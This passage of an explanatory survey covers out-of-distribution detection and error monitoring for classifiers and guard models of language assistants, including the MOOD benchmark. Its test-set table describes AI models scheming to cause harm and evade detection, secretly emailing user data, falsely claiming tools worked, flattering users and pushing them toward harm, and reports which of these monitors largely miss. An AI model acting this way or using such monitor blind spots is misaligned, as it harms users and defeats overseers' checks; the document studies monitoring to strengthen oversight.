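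$$\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h} R_D(h)\Bigr] \le \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n) \to 0,$$

for every mixture under consideration. In words, with enough familiar examples, the method must come as close as desired to the best available detector, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

Detecting a single unfamiliar input is impossible in general if some texts can come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar distribution. Suppose "I need help with my account" makes up 1% of a bank's familiar messages, and familiar and unfamiliar messages arrive equally often. The best detector flags this message if it makes up 10% of the unfamiliar messages, but accepts it if it makes up 0.1%. The bank's training messages are the same in both cases, so no method can learn from them which detector is better.

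Fang and colleagues proved that detection can fail even if the two distributions never overlap. No finite sample includes every kind of familiar input. If none of the bank's labelled messages mentions a card stuck in a cash machine, a new message about one might be a rare kind of familiar request or something unfamiliar. A larger sample might settle this case, but other cases would still be unclear.

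Their theory also includes positive results. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable for detectors built from fully connected networks exactly when the set of possible inputs is finite. Text of limited length meets this condition, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a realistic sample will be enough. BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 word pieces allows roughly $6 \times 10^{44}$ different texts of only ten pieces. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

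Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give a more hopeful answer by relaxing the definition of learnability to let the number of examples needed depend on the distribution. Detection is then learnable if more than some known distance $\tau$ separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, or if the two distributions don't overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density. Ruling out overlap alone still isn't enough, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

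If there is a gap, any input within $\tau$ of a training example must be familiar, so the detector accepts it and flags everything else. This is the nearest-neighbour score with $k = 1$ and no scaling, so the theorem gives a reason to expect that score to work when the gap exists. Whether it exists depends on the vectors. Without fine-tuning, Uppaal and colleagues' model left a clear gap between newsgroup posts and CLINC150 queries but none between different news topics.

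### Whether the scores measure the right thing

Li and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that a detector should estimate whether an input came from a different distribution. Distance scores instead measure whether the input's vector is unusual, and logit scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose. A confidence threshold might therefore flag a familiar but ambiguous input, such as "problem with my card", and accept an unfamiliar one that seems clear, such as the mortgage question.

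Image classifiers can be unsure about familiar pictures and confident about unfamiliar ones. Some ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label could be right, and the classifiers were unsure about them. Logit scores barely distinguished these photographs from pictures of new classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Unfamiliar pictures of striped textures got confidence as high as familiar pictures did. Across 14 models, the logit scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures on average.

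The objection also applies to perplexity and raw likelihood. They measure how improbable an input is among familiar data, which doesn't determine how likely it is to have come from somewhere else. Suppose familiar inputs are single numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones come from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. The values 2 and −2 are equally improbable among the familiar inputs, so they get the same likelihood score. But 2 is 7.4 times as likely under the unfamiliar curve as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times less likely under the unfamiliar curve.

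The likelihood ratio partly answers this because it compares two distributions. How well it works depends on how well the base model represents the unfamiliar texts, which explains both its success on other domains and its trouble with deliberate misspellings. The learnability results imply that any other detector also needs some assumption about what the unfamiliar inputs are like.

Li and colleagues' claim that some errors are irreducible is too strong. They trained a linear classifier on the vectors of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures and took its accuracy as the best that any distance score could achieve. Even with the largest model they tried, the classifier's error was more than 5%, but a nonlinear detector might use the same vectors better. Arora and colleagues trained a similar reference classifier on word counts to separate familiar from new news topics. It scored 0.720, lower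 than the 0.789 for maximum softmax probability, which used no examples of the new topics.

Their one experiment on text also shows that missing an OOD input can be harmless. A classifier trained on MNLI failed to flag more than 95% of the sentence pairs from SNLI, another collection for the same task, so its confidence was useless for telling the two collections apart. But the labels still apply to SNLI, and in Arora and colleagues' tests, a different classifier trained on MNLI labelled 80.4% of the SNLI pairs correctly, only 4.4 points below its accuracy on familiar pairs. Flagging all of SNLI would therefore have discarded mostly correct answers.

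How much this matters depends on the consequences of a wrong label. Chen and colleagues argue that when mistakes are serious, it is reasonable to reject any text from a new domain, since accuracy there tends to fall. Li and colleagues advise developers to decide first whether a classifier should handle changed inputs or flag them. The bank wants its classifier to handle "card gone help" and flag the mortgage question. A detector that is sensitive to style may instead flag "card gone help", which looks nothing like the old letters, and accept the mortgage question, which could have come from one.

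## What catches the inputs a classifier would get wrong?

A bank that rejects every unfamiliar message will lose many that its classifier would have labelled correctly, and it will still miss errors on familiar messages. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) proposes a more useful target, called out-of-model-scope detection. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's label for an input and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct label, the ideal monitor is

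$$m_f(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f(x) = \Omega(x) \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This monitor accepts "card gone help" if the classifier labels it *lost card*, and it always flags the mortgage question, because no label is right. Nobody can build it exactly, since that would require having the correct label for every input. Developers can approximate it by combining a classifier with OOD detectors, by passing uncertain inputs to a larger model, or by training another model to predict the classifier's errors. All three have caught errors in published tests, but they work much worse when the classifier is wrong with high confidence.

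### A benchmark with gaps in the training data

Released guard models are hard to test on unfamiliar kinds of harm, because their developers may have trained them on almost every kind a researcher can think of. If a researcher finds a new kind, developers will probably train the next version on it. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own guard models on data that left out seven kinds of harm. Their paper, *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, describes the benchmark, which they call MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

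The guards' training set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues took prompts from a public collection, had a language model write replies with a chosen level of harm, and had another model judge how harmful each reply was. They fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the largest of which are much larger than a small classifier. The seven test sets contain the missing kinds of harm.

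| Test set | What the assistant does | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request that the user has disguised, for example in a cipher | 583 |
| Missing tools | Claims that a software tool worked when it failed or didn't exist | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool use | Secretly uses a tool, for example to email the user's data to someone | 1,488 |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | 1,998 |
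| Scheming | Plans in its written reasoning to cause harm and avoid detection | 1,006 |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user and endorses whatever they believe | 2,203 |
| Controlling | Subtly pushes the user into harmful actions | 1,499 |

In the first four sets, the prompts differ from those in training. In the other three, the prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, and only the replies are new.

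The base models had probably read about most of these things in pretraining, so the test sets are outside only the fine-tuning distribution. Feng and colleagues also had a language model check a sample of the training conversations for the missing kinds of harm. It found each kind in less than 3% of the sample, except controlling replies, which it found in 7.8%. They attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the language model. If some are real, the results for controlling replies are too optimistic.

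They set every monitor's threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, or about 22 of the 2,160 in the test set, and then measured recall on each unsafe set.

### Adding detectors to a guard

A guard's score and a detector's score can have very different scales. The Mahalanobis distances in this study typically ranged from 50 to 100, while the guards' logits were much smaller. Feng and colleagues therefore added the scores with a weight $\lambda$:

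$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ was set to the largest value that did not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations at the 1% threshold. This rule uses no unfamiliar conversations, so the seven test sets did not influence the choice.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the threshold is 4. A conversation with a guard score of 1 and a distance of 50 gets a combined score of 3.5 and passes. With a distance of 70, it gets 4.5 and the monitor flags it. But if the guard classifies the conversation as safe with high confidence and gives it a score of −5, the distance would have to exceed 180 for the monitor to flag it. Adding the scores therefore differs from flagging a conversation whenever either the guard or the detector would flag it alone, because a very low guard score can offset a large distance.

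The next table gives recall in percent for guards built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The ensemble uses the highest score from its five guards.

| Test set | Guard | Ensemble | Guard + perplexity | Guard + distance | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 90.3 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
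| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 28.8 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 48.2 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 80.4 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar sets | 31.3 | 29.5 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

The guard caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations but an average of only 31.3% of unfamiliar ones. Adding both detectors raised the unfamiliar average to 39.2%. Feng and colleagues report these averages as 38.8% and 45.7%, but their figures include the familiar set and so overstate performance on unfamiliar harm.

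The ensemble didn't help because its five members gave highly correlated scores, so the highest score was close to a single guard's.

A developer could get much of the detectors' benefit by accepting more false alarms. When Feng and colleagues let the guard alone flag 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1%, its average, as they calculated it, rose from 38.8% to 44.1%, about three-quarters of the gain from adding both detectors. The distance detector helped more at the looser threshold, raising the average from 44.1% to 56.3%. At a stricter threshold of 0.5%, no detector added more than about 2 points.

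### Why perplexity and distance help on different sets

Perplexity is an average over all the tokens in a conversation, so it rises most when many of them are unusual. Extremely sycophantic replies contain unusual flattery almost throughout, but when an assistant falsely claims that a tool worked, only a few tokens reveal the problem. This fits the results, since adding perplexity raised recall by 9 points on sycophancy and slightly lowered it on both tool sets.

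Feng and colleagues plotted the vectors of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 guard in two dimensions. The familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies also lay near this line, while the tool and code conversations lay further from it. Feng and colleagues report that the distance detector helped most on the sets far from the line.

That is true only of relative gains. Recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative increase but a smaller absolute one than the gains of 6.5 points on sycophancy and 6.2 on controlling replies. The plot may explain which conversations the detector finds unusual, but not where it catches the most additional harm.

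The distance detector worked best with vectors from the fine-tuned guard. With the pretrained model's vectors, the paper's average was 39% to 40%, barely above the guard alone. In Uppaal and colleagues' tests, the pretrained model's vectors were better for detecting a new domain, while fine-tuned vectors were better for detecting new topics within the same source. The MOOD results may resemble the second case because several test sets contain new behaviour in otherwise familiar conversations.

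Image detectors are also inconsistent. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) tested recent detectors on five kinds of shift. They were good at recognising new classes, which is what most researchers had designed them for, but unreliable on the other kinds of shift. Combining the detectors' scores, using a statistical model of how they vary together, gave more consistent results.

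### False alarms on harmless Swahili

To measure how often monitors wrongly flag unfamiliar conversations, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe ones into Swahili. The 9-billion-parameter guard alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9%, and adding distance raised it to 98.4%. All these monitors had the same 1% false positive rate on familiar safe conversations, so a test on familiar data alone would not have shown the difference.

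Feng and colleagues then added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data the detector learns to treat as familiar. The share of Swahili conversations it flagged fell to 7.6%, and recall on the unsafe sets didn't change. This fix is easy for a developer who knows that Swahili is the problem. But customers may also write in Wolof, paste in spreadsheets or use a new product name, and someone has to notice each case and confirm that it is harmless.

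The repair might also let harmful Swahili through. Once the detector treats Swahili as familiar, the guard has to recognise harm in it mostly on its own. The guard's false positive rate of zero doesn't show that it can, because a guard that called everything in Swahili safe would have the same rate. The benchmark contains no unsafe Swahili conversations to test this with.

### Larger guards and more varied training data

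Making the guard larger also helped, but only moderately. The table gives average recall on the seven unfamiliar sets, in percent.

| Base model | Guard alone | Guard + both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5 | 37.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4 | 27.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3 | 39.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9 | 33.3 |

The smallest Qwen guard with detectors did slightly better than a Qwen guard 20 times its size without them. The paper emphasises this result, but it doesn't hold for Gemma, where the smallest guard with detectors scored 5.5 points below the largest one alone. The detectors barely improved the largest Gemma guard. Feng and colleagues used the same training settings for every size and suggest these may not have suited the 27-billion-parameter model.

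Size made even less difference in *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark that splits a harmful computer task into steps that each look harmless. Qwen3Guard models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters each detected between 15.3% and 16.6% of the tasks when given all the steps together. *AgentHazard* attributes the low detection rates to the models' training data, an explanation that fits the near-identical results across sizes.

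Feng and colleagues also tested whether more varied training data would help guards recognise harms that the data did not include. Adding more test sets to the training data could give a misleading answer, because some of the sets are similar. For example, training a guard on one kind of deception about tools helps it recognise the other.

They therefore compared two ways of using the same additional data. For the union, they trained six guards, each on the original data plus one other test set, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. For the all-but-one guard, they trained one model on the original data plus all six sets. If variety itself helps, this single guard should catch conversations that none of the six did. The table gives recall in percent for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma guards.

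| Set left out of training | Original guard | Union of six guards | All-but-one guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 58.4 | 81.6 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 |

The single guard did much better than the union on scheming and hidden tool use, and slightly worse or about the same on most other sets. Only the advantage on scheming was consistent across the six base models. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone.

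The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single guard, which may flag only 1% of familiar safe conversations. Each of the six guards in the union may also flag 1%, so together they may flag up to 6%. At equal false positive rates, training one guard on varied harms would probably look better than it does here. The single guards also averaged 51.8% on the seven sets, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both detectors. Collecting examples of more kinds of harm, where possible, may help more than adding a detector, though insecure code remained almost undetected either way.

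### Passing inputs to a larger model

Deferral means passing an input to a larger model or a person instead of labelling it. A series of models in which each defers difficult inputs to the next is called a cascade. The usual rule is to defer an input when the classifier's top probability is below a threshold.

A risk-coverage curve shows how well such a rule could work. Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier keeps, and risk is the error rate among them. To draw the curve, a developer sorts $N$ labelled test inputs from most to least confident and calculates the risk $R(k)$ among the top $k$, for every $k$. The area under the curve is the average of these risks:

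$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R(k)$$

Suppose a classifier's labels for five messages, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the area is about 0.20. If the first error had been on the most confident message instead, the risk would start at 1 and the area would be about 0.50. The classifier gets three of the five messages right in both cases, but in the second case its confidence is a poor guide to which ones.

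Now suppose the bank's classifier keeps 90% of its messages and labels 97% of those correctly. It passes the other 10% to a larger model, which labels 90% of them correctly. The overall accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 0.97 + 0.1 \times 0.90 = 0.963.$$

If the small classifier labelled only 60% of the difficult messages correctly, its accuracy without help would be 93.3%. The cascade removes almost half of those errors, and the bank runs the larger model on only one message in ten.

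The cascade doesn't catch errors that the classifier makes confidently. It gets 963 out of 1,000 of these messages right. If 50 mortgage questions are added and the classifier confidently labels them all *lost card*, it keeps 950 messages, and its accuracy on them falls from 97% to 91.9%. Overall accuracy falls to 963 out of 1,050, or 91.7%. The larger model might have recognised every mortgage question, but it never receives them, so even a perfect larger model would raise overall accuracy only to 92.7%. The prompt-injection detectors that Biswas tested would cause the same problem.

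Confidence can also be a poor rule when the classifier is well calibrated, because it shows only how likely the small model is to be right. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that the best rule depends on both models. Let $\eta_1(x)$ and $\eta_2(x)$ be the chances that the small and large models label $x$ correctly, and let $c$ be the cost of running the large model, measured in the same units as accuracy. The best rule passes on an input if

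$$\eta_2(x) - \eta_1(x) > c.$$

A small model might have a 60% chance of labelling one message correctly, where a large model has a 62% chance. For a second message, the chances might be 80% and 99%. A threshold on the small model's confidence passes on the first message before the second, although the large model would raise the chance of a correct label by only 2 percentage points on the first, compared with 19 on the second. If passing a message on is worthwhile only when the gain exceeds 5 points, the best rule passes on only the second.

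Jitkrittum and colleagues show that confidence is good enough if it ranks inputs in the same order as this difference, as it does, for example, when the larger model is equally accurate on all inputs. Confidence can fail when the larger model is good at only some kinds of input, when many labels are wrong, or when the data has shifted since training.

### Predicting which inputs to pass on

A developer can try to learn from examples which inputs to pass from a small classifier to a larger one. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did this with two of Meta's guard models, Llama Guard 3 1B and Llama Guard 3 8B. On one test set, the small guard had an F1 of 0.670 and the large one 0.705. An ideal router that used the large guard only when it was right and the small one was wrong would have reached 0.810, while passing on just 5.1% of the inputs. It would beat the large guard because the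 small guard is right about some inputs that the large one gets wrong. This ideal router can't be used in practice because it needs the correct labels.

SafeRoute, by Lee and colleagues, trains a small network to predict which inputs a small guard model gets wrong and a large one gets right, so that those inputs can be passed on to the large guard. The network takes the vector from the small guard's last layer as its input. Its F1 for finding these inputs averaged 0.496 over six test sets. A simpler rule, which passed on inputs when the small guard's top probability was below about 89%, scored 0.347, and temperature scaling lowered that to 0.166.

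The router did better than the uncertainty rule on five of the six sets, including some from sources outside its training data. On the sixth, a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the uncertainty rule scored 0.417 and the router 0.350. An F1 of about 0.5 is also far from ideal, partly because the router has no direct information about the large guard. Lee and colleagues improved accuracy by giving it the large guard's vectors, but this made the whole system slower than running the large guard on every input.

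In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) studied a harder version of the problem, in which a company sees only a guard's verdict, with no probability or internal vectors, and its staff may not read users' messages. A separate model receives the message and the verdict and predicts whether the verdict is correct. They trained and tested these predictors on 13 datasets, leaving one out of training each time. The table gives average accuracy on the left-out datasets, in percent. The last three columns show how accurately each predictor judged the guard's verdicts.

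| Guard | Guard's own accuracy | GPT-5.4 with ten examples, best version | Fine-tuned Phi-4 14B | Small network on text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58 | 84.0 | 73.4 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68 | 78.9 | 76.1 | 70.6 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69 | 82.7 | 76.2 | 70.3 |

Assuming that every verdict is correct would score the same as the guard's accuracy, so all these predictors add some information. But a guard has only two labels, so knowing that its verdict is wrong means knowing the right one. A predictor that is right 84% of the time could therefore serve as a guard with 84% accuracy. GPT-5.4's results may mainly show that it is a better guard than the three it checked, and the comparison doesn't include GPT-5.4 labelling the messages directly. The predictors that need less compute are less open to this explanation, but they also helped less. The fine-tuned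 Phi-4 improved on the guard for only seven to nine of the 13 datasets.

The company can also use the predictors' scores to decide which verdicts to accept. If it tolerates errors in 10% of accepted verdicts, the best predictors let it accept 24% to 36% of all verdicts, depending on the guard. If it tolerates errors in 15%, it can accept 38% to 52%. More than half of the verdicts would usually still need another check. Faulkner and colleagues calculated these figures from the test data after seeing which verdicts were wrong, whereas the company would have to choose its threshold in advance.

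Choosing that threshold would be difficult because the scores were poorly calibrated on the left-out datasets, where even the lowest expected calibration error was 0.206. Faulkner and colleagues recommend using the scores to rank verdicts rather than to estimate a guard's accuracy.

### Checking for severe shift first

When inputs differ so much from the training data that a classifier gets nearly all of them wrong, no confidence threshold can find a useful group to keep. Zheng, Li and colleagues demonstrated this in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, a preprint from August 2026. Their models had to find the names of people, organisations and places in a text, either by labelling individual words or by listing the names, rather than choose one label for the whole text. They trained BERT and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 1,014 sentences from company filings,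 then tested them on other filings, financial news and tweets about general topics.

| Measure | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's F1 (%) | 70.3 | 38.3 | 24.1 |
| AUROC of BERT's confidence | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.615 |
| AUROC of Qwen's probability for its whole answer | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
| AUROC of Qwen's probability for the name alone | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |

Here AUROC measures how well a score separates correct names from incorrect ones. BERT's confidence did this very well on filings but not much better than guessing elsewhere. The score that worked best for Qwen also changed. Qwen wrote its answers in a fixed format, with punctuation and field names that were easy to predict in any text, so the average probability over the whole answer stayed above 0.9 on tweets, even for wrong answers. Using only the tokens of each name avoided this.

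Zheng and colleagues then kept only the sentences about which Qwen was most confident. On filings, the share of sentences with an error fell from 34.3% to below 2% when they kept the top 40%. On news, it fell from 58.8% to between about 15% and 25%, but only when they kept a small share of the sentences. On tweets, about 95% of the sentences had an error, and they could not find a large enough group with few errors with any score.

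The result on filings is probably less useful than it looks. The test has 299 filing sentences and only 295 names, so many sentences probably contain none, and the classifier can easily get those right by marking no names. When the researchers ranked individual names instead of sentences, keeping the top 60% raised the share of correct names only from 40.5% to 56.4%. The tweets average two names each, so a tweet without errors is less likely to begin with.

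Asking Qwen the same question five times did not reliably reveal its errors either. On news and tweets, names that appeared in all five answers were correct less often than some names that appeared in fewer. On tweets, the model consistently picked out prominent capitalised words, so its answers agreed on the same mistake.

Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend checking for severe shift before using confidence. A developer would first test whether the text comes from a supported domain, then apply a confidence threshold if it does or send it to a person if it doesn't. Zheng and colleagues didn't build or test the domain check, so its errors are unknown. The MOOD results suggest that a distance detector could easily recognise a new language, but might also flag nearly all the harmless text in it.

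### How many flags are correct

Even a very good detector will produce mostly false alarms if the inputs it looks for are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 inputs a day, 100 of them unfamiliar, and its detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 95 of the unfamiliar inputs and 999 of the other 99,900. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 8.7\%.$$

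A person who spends one minute on each flag would need about 18 hours to check all 1,094. At 39% recall, which is about the average for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma guard with both detectors, fewer than 4% of the flags would be correct.

False alarms would also increase if ordinary users sent kinds of input that weren't in the detector's training data. If 1,000 of the 99,900 ordinary inputs were harmless conversations in Swahili and the detector flagged 98.4% of them, total flags would rise to 2,068, and only 4.6% of those would be correct.

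The false positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of the flags to be correct at 95% recall. Recall would normally fall at such a strict threshold. A developer would also need many more harmless examples than MOOD's 2,160 familiar safe conversations to set the threshold, since a sample of that size would contain only about two false alarms.

A cascade can reduce the number of flags that people have to check. Suppose a larger model reviews the original 1,094 flags, confirms 90% of the correct ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. About 86 correct flags and 50 false alarms remain, so 63% of the remaining flags are correct, and a person can check them in a little over two hours. Recall falls from 95% to about 86%. The larger model may wrongly confirm more than 5% of the false alarms if the odd wording that triggered the detector also causes errors in the larger model.
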